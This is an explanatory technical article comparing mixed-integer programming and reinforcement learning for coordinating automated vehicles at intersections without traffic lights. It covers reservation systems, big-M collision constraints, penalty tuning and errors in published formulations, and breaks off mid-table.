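# Reinforcement learning and mixed-integer optimisation for managing autonomous vehicles at intersections

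## Intersections without traffic lights

Autonomous intersection management (AIM) coordinates automated vehicles through intersections with computed commands or reservations instead of traffic lights. A traffic light holds one road while the other moves, but AIM coordinates vehicles individually, so a car from the north and a car from the east can cross the same patch of road a second or two apart without either one stopping. AIM is intended to improve safety as well as reduce delay. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020) cites a US survey of crash causes in which 36% of the crashes were intersection-related.

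Most of the literature assumes that every vehicle is automated and connected by radio, because the controller has to know where each vehicle is and each vehicle has to follow the controller's instructions. *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (Tzortzoglou, Zhu and Malikopoulos, 2026) cites work suggesting that full adoption of such vehicles is unlikely before 2060.

### Route, crossing order and acceleration

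A person or system must decide which streets each vehicle takes, when it goes relative to the others, and how hard it accelerates or brakes.

Designers often assign routing to a separate upper layer because routes change slowly and concern the whole network. Tzortzoglou and colleagues use this design on a benchmark network of 24 junctions. Their upper layer routes automated vehicles using estimated travel times on each road. A lower layer at each junction sets the vehicles' trajectories and the signals, which are still needed because the traffic includes human drivers. In simulation, the two layers together did better than either alone. However, an intersection that handles traffic well attracts drivers, and *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) warns that local improvements can make congestion worse overall.

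A conflict area is a piece of road where two vehicles' paths cross and which only one vehicle may occupy at a time. The crossing order is the sequence in which vehicles pass through it. Zhong and colleagues count 16 points where paths conflict at a standard intersection with four approaches. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of vehicles. Ten vehicles that all need the same conflict area can pass through it in 3,628,800 orders.

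Once the crossing order is known, choosing accelerations, which are continuous, is usually the easier task. Many methods therefore handle the two separately. *A Semi-Distributed Interior Point Algorithm for Optimal Coordination of Automated Vehicles* (Hult, Zanon and colleagues, 2021) describes methods in which a rule such as first come, first served or a simplified optimisation picks the order, and a second program then computes the accelerations. In *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026) keep this split but use a large language model to assign right of way among the approaches, and a fixed formula turns each assignment into speeds. The system queries the model when a vehicle is 400 metres away and applies the advised speeds from 200 metres, which leaves about 14 seconds for the model to respond. They have so far tested the system only in simulation.

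### Reservations and central control

The classic form of AIM is the reservation system that Dresner and Stone (2008) describe in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. A program in each vehicle sends a request to the intersection manager, a program at the intersection, to reserve a block of space and time. The request gives the vehicle's expected arrival time and speed, its size, and its ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the crossing step by step. If the vehicle, with a safety buffer around it, would need a tile that another vehicle has already reserved for that moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation.

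The manager considers only two ways of crossing: accelerating to top speed on entry, and holding the arrival speed. It does not let vehicles arriving at around 10 metres per second or less hold their speed, because they would occupy the tiles for too long. A vehicle without a booking slows down and tries again. It never enters without a confirmation, so a lost message can delay it but cannot cause a collision.

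In Dresner and Stone's simulation of an intersection with three lanes in each direction, average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It was never more than a second above the delay in a hypothetical case where vehicles pass through one another. The first-come-first-served rule performed less well in later comparisons. It lets a single car from a side street break up a column of vehicles on the main road, and it favours approaches with more lanes, since more vehicles there can reserve passage at the same time. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation of a main road with five signalised intersections, ordinary traffic signals outperformed first-come-first-served reservations at every level of demand except the lowest.

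The tight spacing also leaves little room for mechanical failure. Vehicles inside the intersection must partly disregard their own sensors, because a planned near miss looks much like an imminent crash. Dresner and Stone simulated an intersection with six lanes each way and suddenly stopped one vehicle inside it. When the manager did nothing, more than 70 vehicles crashed. When it refused new bookings and broadcast an emergency message, the average fell to one or two.

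In a reservation system, each vehicle computes its own approach and drives itself to the intersection. Alternatively, one controller can continuously send acceleration commands to every vehicle. Dresner and Stone argued against such central control because it creates a single point of failure, needs enormous computing power and takes over driving that vehicles can do well alone. In *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning*, Mirzaei and Givargis (2017) accept that central control cannot cover a city and propose applying it to a "zone", a rectangle of local streets with a few intersections. Vehicles in distant zones do not affect each other, so each zone can have its own controller, with some overlap at the borders.

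They base their argument for central control on the type of road. Reservations suit main roads, where intersections are far apart and vehicles travel at similar speeds. On small streets with stop signs at every corner, slowing a vehicle slightly well before the crossing can remove the conflict. The two approaches overlap, since the confirmation in a reservation system already fixes the vehicle's acceleration inside the intersection. Central control also sets its acceleration on the streets between intersections.

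### The vehicle model

Both schools need a way to predict where a vehicle will be, and both mostly use the same simple one. A vehicle has a position p along its lane, a speed v and an acceleration u, which is the command. Time advances in steps of fixed length h, and at each step

p(next) = p + h·v

v(next) = v + h·u

with v kept between zero and a maximum speed and u kept between the hardest braking and the strongest acceleration the vehicle can manage. Some versions add a term ½h²u to the position to account for the change of speed within the step.

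In this form, each vehicle follows a fixed path and can only change its speed, so avoiding a collision at a crossing depends on timing. Hult and colleagues express this as a condition that the first vehicle must leave the conflict area no later than the second enters it. When two vehicles share a lane, the one behind must stay a set distance back.

The other common form lets vehicles move in the plane. Each vehicle has two coordinates, two speeds and two accelerations, updated by the same rule. Each also has a clearance circle of radius R, so the centres of any two vehicles must stay at least 2R apart. This model treats a vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction, which no car can do. Dresner and Stone's simulator is more realistic, with a heading, a steering angle and a wheelbase, but its equations contain sines, cosines and a tangent. The point model's equations of motion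 contain only sums and multiples, so it is far easier to include in an optimisation problem.

A planner that uses fixed time steps and checks separation only once per step can miss vehicles coming too close between checks. Two vehicles crossing at right angles, each at 15 metres per second, move about 2.1 metres relative to each other in a tenth of a second. The designer has to allow for this movement with a shorter step or a wider margin.

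### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

An optimisation problem has variables to choose, an objective to minimise (here usually travel time or delay) and constraints that the solution must satisfy. In a mixed-integer program (MIP), some of the variables must be whole numbers. For intersections, these are mostly binary (0 or 1) and represent choices such as which of two vehicles goes first. The remaining variables, such as positions and accelerations, can take any value within their limits. If the objective and constraints are all linear, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A quadratic objective makes it an MIQP, and nonlinear terms more generally make it an MINLP.

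The whole-number requirement makes these problems hard. Without it, a linear problem is easy to solve even at large sizes, and branch and bound, the standard exact method, takes advantage of this. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, describe the procedure for the linear case. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting problem, called the relaxation. Its optimum is a bound, because restoring the requirement cannot improve the result. If a variable that should be whole comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem in two, rounding that variable down in one branch and up in the other, and repeats. It discards a branch if the relaxation there has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the best solution found so far that meets the requirement.

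A small example shows the saving. Suppose vehicles A, B and C could reach a shared conflict area after 10, 11 and 13 seconds, and each occupies it for 2 seconds. There are six possible orders and three binary variables, one for each pair of vehicles. The solver goes through the following steps:

| Orders fixed so far | Lowest total delay in the relaxation | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | Branches on A and B |
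| B before A | 3 s | Sets aside for now |
| A before B | 1 s | Branches on B and C |
| A before B, B before C | 2 s | Keeps as a complete schedule |
| A before B, C before B | 4 s | Discards, since 4 is worse than 2 |

The zero in the first row is an artefact of the relaxation. A binary variable set to one half means that neither vehicle goes first, and in the usual formulation, with big-M constraints that a binary variable can switch off, this lets both vehicles cross at once. After the fourth row, the solver has a feasible schedule with a delay of 2 seconds. It can therefore discard the branch it set aside, whose bound is 3, without working out where C would fit in it. This proves that the order A, B, C is optimal.

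Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, and pruning may not keep the search short. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. A solver stopped early can still be useful, because it returns the best schedule found so far and a bound on how much better any other could be. The proof of optimality is subject to rounding, and commercial solvers by default accept a gap of 0.0001% to 0.01%. Hoen and Gleixner rechecked one academic solver's decisions in exact arithmetic and found that the vast majority were correct, with errors concentrated in numerically difficult problems.

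### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error in an environment, which in this field is nearly always a traffic simulator. At each time step the agent receives the state, for example the position and speed of every vehicle, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration for each vehicle. The simulator then moves the vehicles and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run of the simulation, from the starting positions until every vehicle has arrived or time has run out.

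A policy is the function that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, which often gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice so that the agent tries different actions during training. The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually each reward is first multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for bringing all vehicles to their destinations is worth 0.37 if it comes after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200, so faster trips score higher even without a separate reward for speed.

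Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Many of the algorithms need only a simulator, not equations describing the traffic. The heavy computation happens during training, after which the network produces its commands in a single, quick calculation, whereas a MIP solver starts a new search for each traffic situation. However, training gives no equivalent of the solver's bound, so one cannot tell from the policy alone how far it is from the best possible one.

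### Constraints and penalties

The most important difference between the two approaches is how they prevent collisions. In a MIP, separation is normally a hard constraint, so a plan in which two vehicles come closer than 2R is not a solution, however much time it would save. In reinforcement learning, the simplest option is to give a large negative reward for each collision, which discourages plans with collisions but still allows them.

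*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places hard constraints and penalties at opposite ends of a scale of safety. At the top, the system satisfies the constraint at every step. In the middle, it does so with at least a stated probability. At the bottom, the objective penalises violations, which only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint.

Penalising collisions in a controller's objective allows it to trade safety for travel time. Suppose the controller minimises travel time in seconds and counts a collision as 1,000 seconds. A manoeuvre that saves 2 seconds at a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash has an expected penalty of 1 second, so the controller should take it. Raising the collision penalty to a million seconds lowers the acceptable risk for the same saving to one in 500,000 but does not eliminate it, and a penalty that large can discourage any movement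 at all.

It may also be impossible to find a penalty weight that gives the intended result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this by minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, which uses exactly the permitted amount. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. No weight gives π/6 because the problem is non-convex, and collision avoidance is non-convex too. They criticise fixed weights on the constrained quantity itself, and exempt classical methods that penalise only violations. But their criticism applies to a designer who wants to keep the probability of a crash below a given level and instead adds a fixed penalty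 per crash. The crash rate then depends on the trade-off that the weight produces, and the designer doesn't set it directly.

Penalties suit preferences such as comfort or fuel use, where trading a little of one for a little of another is reasonable. They also need no explicit model of how vehicles move, which the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives as their main advantage. For collisions, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) favours hard constraints, although these require an accurate model and lead to some excess caution.

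A hard constraint excludes collisions from the plan, but because the plan depends on a model, vehicles can still collide if the model's assumptions are wrong. Hult and colleagues, for example, assume for simplicity that there are no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, so their constraints as written don't protect those people. Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint. The solver then has no plan to send while the vehicles are still moving, so the controller needs a fallback.

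## The case for exact optimisation: collisions excluded by constraints

Supporters of mixed-integer programming value hard separation constraints because they rule out collisions in a plan before any vehicle acts on it. Le and Malikopoulos (2025) make this argument in *Distributed Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Mixed-Traffic Intersection Control*, which considers an intersection shared by automated vehicles and human drivers. They write that optimisation enforces safety constraints explicitly, while controllers trained by reinforcement learning typically cannot ensure safety in real time.

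### What a solver can prove

*Optimal Anchor Placement for Wireless Localization in Mixed LOS and NLOS Scenarios* (2026), a paper on positioning radio equipment, states that branch and bound can certify that a solution satisfies every constraint, that it is within a stated distance of the best possible one, or that no solution exists. Branch and bound can provide the same proofs when it is used to coordinate vehicles.

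For safety, satisfying every constraint matters more than finding the best plan. Any plan the solver returns keeps each pair of vehicles the required distance apart at each time step of the model. A controller that has to interrupt the solver may therefore get a plan with longer travel times, but one that still keeps this separation.

Solvers express the distance from the optimum as a gap. *MIPGap*, a documentation page for the commercial solver Gurobi, defines the gap as the difference between the plan's objective value and the bound, divided by the objective value. If the best plan so far has an objective value of 100 vehicle-seconds and the bound is 98, the gap is 2%, and further searching can save at most 2 vehicle-seconds.

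Schouwenaars (2006), in *Safe Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls these algorithms complete, meaning they find a feasible plan if one exists. If the solver reports that a problem is infeasible, no safe plan exists within the model. A failed training run in reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because a better policy may still exist.

Schouwenaars, How and Feron give an example of infeasibility in *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*. They simulated an aircraft that could detect obstacles only within 30 metres and planned six seconds ahead, replanning every second. It flew into a dead end too narrow to turn round in. After 17 seconds the program became infeasible, correctly indicating a crash that could no longer be avoided. When they required every plan to end in a circle that the aircraft could fly indefinitely, it took another route and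 arrived safely.

The proofs apply to the program as written, including its time limit. If a program gives the vehicles 200 steps to arrive and the quickest safe plan takes 201, the solver will report the problem as infeasible even though a safe plan exists.

### Origins in aircraft planning

The usual way of writing collision avoidance as a mixed-integer program comes from aerospace. In *Mixed integer programming for multi-vehicle path planning*, Schouwenaars, De Moor and colleagues (2001) looked for the most fuel-efficient paths for several vehicles that had to avoid obstacles and each other. They expressed collision avoidance with linear inequalities and integer variables, so they could solve the problem with CPLEX, an ordinary commercial solver.

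Richards and How (2002), in *Aircraft Trajectory Planning With Collision Avoidance Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, used the same kind of constraint for aircraft flying at one altitude. They surrounded each aircraft with a rectangle that no other aircraft may enter. Two aircraft are safely apart if one is far enough to the east, west, north or south of the other. Each condition has a binary variable, and setting it to 1 switches the condition off. Another constraint allows at most three of the four conditions to be off at each time step, so at least one always applies.

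In one test, three aircraft had to cross a circle, and their straight paths would have met at the centre. The solver's plan sent them round each other as if on a roundabout. At the 18th time step they were exactly the safety distance apart in one direction. Richards and How contrast this with penalty methods, in which the weight on avoidance has no obvious relation to the resulting distance and may need tuning.

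They also minimised travel time directly. For each aircraft and time step, a binary variable records whether the aircraft arrives at that step, and the objective adds up the arrival times. Many different plans arrive at the same step, which can slow the search. Adding a tiny penalty on the force used cut the solution time from 142 seconds to 49 for one aircraft on a 60-second flight among fixed obstacles.

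Schouwenaars made planning faster by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and replanning as the vehicles moved. In one simulation, three aircraft on crossing paths replanned every five seconds, and a 2 GHz desktop computer always finished in time. He also reports flight tests with two helicopters and with an autonomous T-33 jet. The survey *Mixed-integer programming in motion planning* reports that the method met with reluctance in the early 2000s and attributes its later spread to faster computers and better theory.

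### A program for a street grid: motion and objective

Mirzaei and Givargis used the ideas of the 2001 paper to write a program for a rectangular grid of local streets, as a baseline for their learned policy. The program is short enough to go through in full.

The vehicles follow the point model in the plane, which has linear equations of motion and gives the program six continuous variables per vehicle and time step. Further constraints fix each vehicle's starting position, set its starting speed to zero and require it to be at its destination at the last step.

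Their experiments use normalised units, with a time step h of 0.01 seconds, a top speed of 0.8, a maximum acceleration of 30 and a safe radius R of 0.02. These values make the vehicles far more agile than real cars. They can stop from top speed in three steps, covering 0.015 units, which is less than their safe radius. A real car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop.

The speed limit applies to each axis separately, so a vehicle moving diagonally can reach 1.13, which is 41% above the nominal maximum. This makes little difference on streets that run along the axes. For aircraft, which fly in every direction, Schouwenaars limits the speed in eight directions, which reduces the excess to at most 8%. Richards and How point out that such extra limits have little effect on computing time because they involve no binary variables.

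The objective in the final version of the program is the sum of every vehicle's squared distance to its destination at every time step. This sum is a proxy for travel time, so a plan proved optimal for the program may not have the shortest total travel time. A vehicle that waits for one step at distance D adds D² to the sum, so waiting 1 unit from the destination adds 25 times as much as waiting 0.2 units from it, although either wait adds one step to the total travel time. The optimal plan may therefore delay several vehicles that have nearly arrived so that one with a long way to go can pass. The arrival variables that Richards and How use avoid this problem, but they add a binary variable for each vehicle and time step.

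### Keeping vehicles apart

Let Δx and Δy be the position of vehicle A minus the position of vehicle B. In the first version of the program, every pair of vehicles must satisfy

Δx² + Δy² ≥ (2R)²

at every time step. This says exactly that two circles of radius R do not overlap, but it is non-convex, which means that a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. Suppose A crosses first in one plan and B crosses first in another. Averaging the two plans position by position can put both vehicles in the middle of the intersection at the same moment.

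In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan. Without convexity, a solver that works by small improvements may stop at a plan in which vehicle A goes first, even if letting vehicle B go first would be quicker.

The first version is an MINLP because it combines these curved constraints with whole-number variables from the street layout. Its objective, the sum of plain distances, is also nonlinear because each distance contains a square root. Mirzaei and Givargis tried to solve it with the AIMMS Outer Approximation (AOA) algorithm, which failed even with two vehicles on a 2-by-2 grid. Outer approximation replaces curves with tangent lines. A tangent to the forbidden circle allows only positions on the side away from the circle, so it can rule out good plans that pass the circle on another side.

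Solvers have improved since then. According to the documentation of GAMS, a modelling system, Gurobi can now solve mixed-integer nonlinear programs to global optimality, either directly or by approximating the curves with straight segments. The failure in 2017 is therefore evidence against one algorithm more than against the formulation. Non-convex problems are still generally harder than convex ones, because the solver may have to subdivide the ranges of continuous variables as well as fix the binary variables.

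The second version replaces the circle with a square. A is far enough from B if it is at least 2R to the east, or to the west, or to the north, or to the south. A linear program has no direct way to express "or", because all its constraints must hold at once. Four binary variables, here called e, w, n and s, solve this:

Δx ≥ 2R·e − M(1 − e)

Δx ≤ −2R·w + M(1 − w)

Δy ≥ 2R·n − M(1 − n)

Δy ≤ −2R·s + M(1 − s)

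e + w + n + s ≥ 1

The first four lines are big-M constraints, where M is a large constant. When e is 1, the first line becomes Δx ≥ 2R, so A must be at least that far east of B. When e is 0, it becomes Δx ≥ −M, which is true wherever the vehicles are. The last line ensures that at least one of the four conditions applies. Richards and How's program uses the reverse convention, in which a 1 switches a condition off, but the result is the same. Every pair of vehicles needs its own four binaries at every time step, so the number of binaries grows quickly with traffic.

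The crossing order follows from the four conditions, and the program has no separate variable for it. Suppose A is heading east and B is heading north, and neither has reached the crossing, so A is both west and north of B. For A to go first, it must stay at least 2R north of B until it is 2R east of B. For B to go first, A must stay at least 2R west of B until it is 2R south of B. The solver compares both orders and chooses the order and the accelerations together, whereas methods that fix the order first can miss a better combination.

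All the constraints are now linear and the objective is quadratic, so the program is an MIQP. Because the objective is also convex, fixing or relaxing the integer variables leaves a convex problem that the solver can solve reliably, and the relaxation gives a valid bound on the optimal value.

The designer has to choose M carefully. Le and Malikopoulos state that M must be at least as large as the greatest violation the switched-off constraint has to allow. In a zone one unit wide, Δx can never be below −1, so M = 1 is enough. A much larger value can undermine the separation constraint, because solvers accept binaries that are slightly off a whole number. Suppose a solver accepts 0.99999 as 1. With M = 10,000, the first line then requires only that Δx ≥ 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, so A may be on top of B. With M = 1, the error is about 0.00001.

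### Keeping vehicles on the street

The other collisions to prevent are with the edge of the street. Mirzaei and Givargis number the north–south streets by column and the east–west streets by row, and give each vehicle a column number c and a row number r at each time step. Both are integer variables. If the north–south streets are a distance W apart, the east–west streets a distance H apart, and every street has width l, a vehicle is on a street when

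|x − c·W| ≤ l/2 − R, or |y − r·H| ≤ l/2 − R

The first condition places the vehicle on a north–south street and the second on an east–west street. Subtracting R keeps the whole circle inside the street. Big-M constraints implement the "or" using two binary variables per vehicle and time step, one for each condition. At least one of the two must be 1. The expressions remain linear because W and H are constants.

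Suppose the streets are 0.1 wide and 0.5 apart in both directions, and R is 0.02, so that l/2 − R is 0.03. A vehicle at (0.52, 0.2) satisfies the first condition with c = 1, because it is 0.02 from the centre line of that street. A vehicle at (0.3, 0.2) is inside a city block, at least 0.2 from every centre line, so no choice of c and r makes its position acceptable. The condition is slightly too strict at corners. A vehicle 0.035 east and 0.035 north of the centre of an intersection is outside both streets' permitted strips, even though its centre is 0.021 from the nearest block, which is more than R.

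Schouwenaars and colleagues use four binaries to keep a vehicle out of a rectangular obstacle, in the same pattern as vehicle separation. Treating every city block as an obstacle would require four binaries per block for each vehicle at every time step. With row and column numbers, each vehicle needs two binaries and two integers, however many blocks there are. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) describes the general technique of dividing the free space into convex regions (here, the streets) and using integer variables to assign each part of a trajectory to a region.

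Numbering streets in this way only works for a perfect rectangular grid. Mirzaei and Givargis give this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, but it is a limitation of their program, not of mixed-integer optimisation. Schouwenaars handles obstacles of arbitrary shape by approximating them with straight-sided shapes, and divides up any hollows so that vehicles can still enter them. Irregular blocks would need more binary variables, but the constraints would have the same form.

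### Circles, squares and diamonds

A norm is a way of measuring distance, and the choice of norm determines which positions count as a collision. With ordinary straight-line distance, those positions form a circle. The 1-norm adds the sizes of Δx and Δy, which gives a diamond. The max-norm takes the larger of the two, which gives a square.

Mirzaei and Givargis write that their constraint uses the 1-norm, but the inequalities they give are for the max-norm, since either Δx or Δy alone must reach 2R. Schouwenaars also describes his square avoidance region as a 1-norm approximation. With R = 0.02, all three distances must be at least 0.04, and they can give different answers:

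| Offset between centres (Δx, Δy) | Straight-line distance | 1-norm | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0) | 0.040, allowed | 0.04, allowed | 0.04, allowed |
| (0.03, 0.03) | 0.042, allowed | 0.06, allowed | 0.03, excluded |
| (0.02, 0.02) | 0.028, excluded | 0.04, allowed | 0.02, excluded |

At an offset of (0.03, 0.03) the circles do not touch, but the max-norm excludes the position, which is safe but wastes some space. At (0.02, 0.02) the circles overlap, and the 1-norm would allow this position. A programmer who implemented the norm named in the paper instead of the paper's inequalities would therefore produce a controller that permits collisions. The 1-norm is safe only with a larger threshold, 2√2·R, or about 0.057 in this case.

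The square wastes the most space along its diagonals, which matters when vehicles cross at right angles. If two vehicles each have a safe radius of 2.5 metres and travel at 10 metres per second, the second can reach the crossing point 0.71 seconds after the first with their circles just touching. The square condition requires a gap of one second. The solver will find the best plan that respects this longer gap, but its proof of optimality does not account for the 0.29 seconds lost to the approximation.

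A designer can recover this time by adding four diagonal conditions, which turn the square into an octagon. If A heads east and goes first, the condition Δx + Δy ≥ 2√2·R keeps A clear of a northbound B for the whole crossing, and at equal speeds it requires no more separation than the circles do. The four added conditions double the number of binary variables for each pair of vehicles.

For two straight paths at right angles, the square condition allows only one vehicle at a time within 2R of the crossing point, which is the same as defining a conflict area there. Le and Malikopoulos write the rule in that form, using each vehicle's position along a fixed lane. At every time step, at least one of two conflicting vehicles must be short of the conflict area or already past it. Like Richards and How's 2002 program, theirs has four conditions joined by "or", four binary variables, and a constraint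 that lets at most three of the conditions be switched off.

### Mistakes in the constraints

A solver enforces the inequalities it is given, even if they differ from what the designer intended. Mirzaei and Givargis write "arg max" in front of both objectives, which maximises the total distance from the destinations when the aim is to minimise it. Both objectives also subtract the destination's x-coordinate from the vehicle's y-coordinate. In the final street constraints, the condition on y uses the column number and block width instead of the row number and block height. These are probably errors in the write-up, because the solver produced a working plan for their small example, but anyone who reimplements the program has to correct them.

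A similar slip affects the constraint that prevents crossing collisions in Le and Malikopoulos' paper. Le and Malikopoulos state that two conflicting vehicles must not be in the conflict area together, but the printed inequalities require only that one of them be past the entry or short of the exit. This is true of any vehicle, even one in the middle of the conflict area. With the signs as printed, the constraint would exclude nothing, and a solver would accept a plan with a collision as feasible. Such an error is easy to fix but may go unnoticed, so it is sensible to check each finished plan independently by computing the distances between vehicles.

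The guarantee also weakens when designers approximate the solution to save time. Le and Malikopoulos solve a relaxed problem, fix the binaries that came out close to 0 or 1, and solve a smaller MIQP for the rest. Fixing some binaries wrongly could leave the smaller problem without a solution, so they let the solver violate its constraints for a penalty, which is higher for safety constraints. This brings back the safety penalties that hard constraints were supposed to replace. If the returned plan violates a separation constraint, the vehicles may collide even in the model, and the controller must reject the plan and use a fallback.

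## The case for a learned policy: TRPO with a built-in stopping rule

A learned policy does most of its computing during training, so it avoids the time pressure that led Le and Malikopoulos to approximate. *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2019) gives this reason for training a policy for a four-way intersection: central controllers were too slow for real-time use.

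The network that Mirzaei and Givargis trained in 2017 needs about 26,000 multiplications for each set of commands with ten vehicles, and each additional vehicle adds 600. Larger networks take longer but can still be fast enough to control traffic. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average times of 24 milliseconds for one vehicle and 38 for three on a desktop graphics card. Its controller sends commands every 100 milliseconds.

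The other argument for a learned policy is that its simulator only has to compute the next state and the reward, whereas a mixed-integer program needs every rule in a form the solver can handle. Mirzaei and Givargis argue that an explicit model becomes intractable once the designer adds obstacles, fuel use or passenger comfort. For example, a fuel model based on a table of engine measurements can go straight into a reward, but an MIQP would need a linear or quadratic approximation of it. Their experiment does not test this advantage, because their simulator moves the vehicles with the same linear equations as their MIQP.

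### States, actions and rewards

Mirzaei and Givargis train a single policy for all n vehicles in a zone. They use Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The state has 4n numbers, two coordinates and two speeds for each vehicle. The action has 2n accelerations, two per vehicle. Because the accelerations cover both directions, the policy also chooses each vehicle's route through the grid.

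The network has three hidden layers of 100 units each and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution for each acceleration. All the distributions have the same variance. The controller draws each command at random from its distribution, and the simulator cuts off any value beyond the vehicle's limits. Mirzaei and Givargis use random draws in operation as well as in training, although a controller in operation could use the means instead.

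The state does not include the vehicles' destinations. Mirzaei and Givargis choose starting points and destinations at random but reuse the same set whenever the simulator resets, so the network learns one set of trips. A different set would require new training, or a network that takes destinations as input and is trained on many of them. This weakens the argument about computation, since training in advance only helps if the policy can handle the situations that later arise.

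The reward at each step is

r = 1, if every vehicle is within 0.05 of its destination

r = −0.1 × (sum of all vehicles' distances to their destinations), otherwise

The discount factor is 0.999, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, or two simulated seconds. A reward for arrival alone would define the task, but the agent would learn nothing from it until random driving happened to bring every vehicle to its destination. The distance term gives the agent feedback on its progress much earlier.

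The distance term influences the policy more than the arrival reward does, although Mirzaei and Givargis describe it as a hint that does not conflict with minimising travel time. Arriving one step later lowers the discounted arrival reward by less than 0.001. The extra step adds a discounted distance penalty of at least 0.004, because at least one vehicle is still 0.05 units or more from its destination. When the distances add up to 1 unit, the penalty is 20 times as large. The policy therefore mainly minimises the vehicles' remaining distances, summed over time, which is a proxy for travel time much like the MIQP's objective. It favours vehicles far from their destinations less strongly than the MIQP does, because the penalty for waiting 1 unit away is 5 times that for waiting 0.2 units away, rather than 25 times.

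### The stopping rule

Nothing in this reward refers to collisions. Mirzaei and Givargis first considered large negative rewards for them, but report that these made the agent so reluctant to move that learning became impractically slow. Collisions also still occurred. They decided instead to build a stopping rule into the simulator, which does the following at every time step:

1. It limits the accelerations to the permitted range and moves the vehicles.
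2. It finds every vehicle that has hit the edge of a street, sets its speed to zero and places it just inside the edge.
3. It finds every vehicle that has come too close to another, sets its speed to zero and pushes it back until it is twice the safe radius from the vehicle it hit.

If two vehicles are 0.03 apart after a step, the simulator stops both and restores the required gap of 0.04. This rule catches every such encounter because two vehicles meeting head-on at top speed approach each other by only 0.016 per step. However, the simulator deals with street edges before it separates vehicles, so separating them can leave one over an edge until the next step.

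The rule represents an emergency system in each vehicle that overrides the controller at close range, although no real system could stop a car instantly or move it backwards. The episode continues after a stop, and the agent receives no penalty beyond the lost time. Mirzaei and Givargis expect this loss to teach the agent to avoid near collisions, because braking and accelerating again take a long time.

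With their settings, a single stop delays a vehicle only slightly. The vehicle regains top speed in three steps, so it loses just under two steps of travel, plus the distance of the push. If giving way would delay it more than that, the policy earns a higher return by letting the rule intervene. The incentive to avoid a stop would be stronger with realistic vehicles, since a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared loses about 3.5 seconds getting back to 50 km/h. The rule also deters vehicles from driving at each other repeatedly, since it stops them each time and they make no progress.

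A policy trained this way depends on the stopping rule. Mirzaei and Givargis intend the policy for vehicles with the emergency system. Without that system, the near collisions that the policy still causes could become crashes.

### Collision penalties since 2017

Mirzaei and Givargis give no figures for their experiments with penalties, but a robotics experiment from the same year shows how such penalties can fail. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used TRPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle, with a penalty for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot still left the safe area. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

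More recent work on intersections shows that penalties can be effective. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026) use a central network that takes as input the same four numbers per vehicle as the 2017 policy. The network sends a list of four numbers to all the vehicles it controls. Each vehicle combines this list with its own position and speed to decide, once per second, whether to accelerate or decelerate. The reward is 50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other step.

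Lifshits and colleagues simulated five vehicles, three of which followed the policy while the other two kept a constant speed. There were 21 collisions in 900 training episodes and none in 100 tests. Zero collisions in 100 tests is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The policy was not over-cautious, since its vehicles crossed in 7.8 steps on average, compared with about 13 for two other learned controllers.

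The penalty of 5 per step helps explain why the vehicles kept moving. A vehicle that stands still for a whole 50-step episode loses 250, nearly as much as in a collision, so the policy has to find a safe way across. Lifshits and colleagues also reward the central network according to the worst-off vehicle. When they used the average over all vehicles instead, the success rate in tests fell from 100% to 80%.

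Yu and colleagues also penalise collisions heavily. Their controller collided or ran out of time in 0.01% to 0.03% of test episodes with up to three controlled vehicles. They first trained it on recordings of real traffic, so it did not have to learn basic driving through random actions.

Penalties remain hard to tune. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, compared three safety terms at a simulated four-way intersection, each with a range of settings. One penalises short distances, and another penalises a short time to collision, assuming that vehicles keep their current velocity. The last uses a control barrier function (CBF), which is non-negative in safe states and comes with a condition on its rate of change that keeps the system in those states. The reward falls when an action breaks this condition. The score is the number of vehicles that reach their exits, minus the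 number of collisions and a small deduction for discomfort:

| Safety term | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
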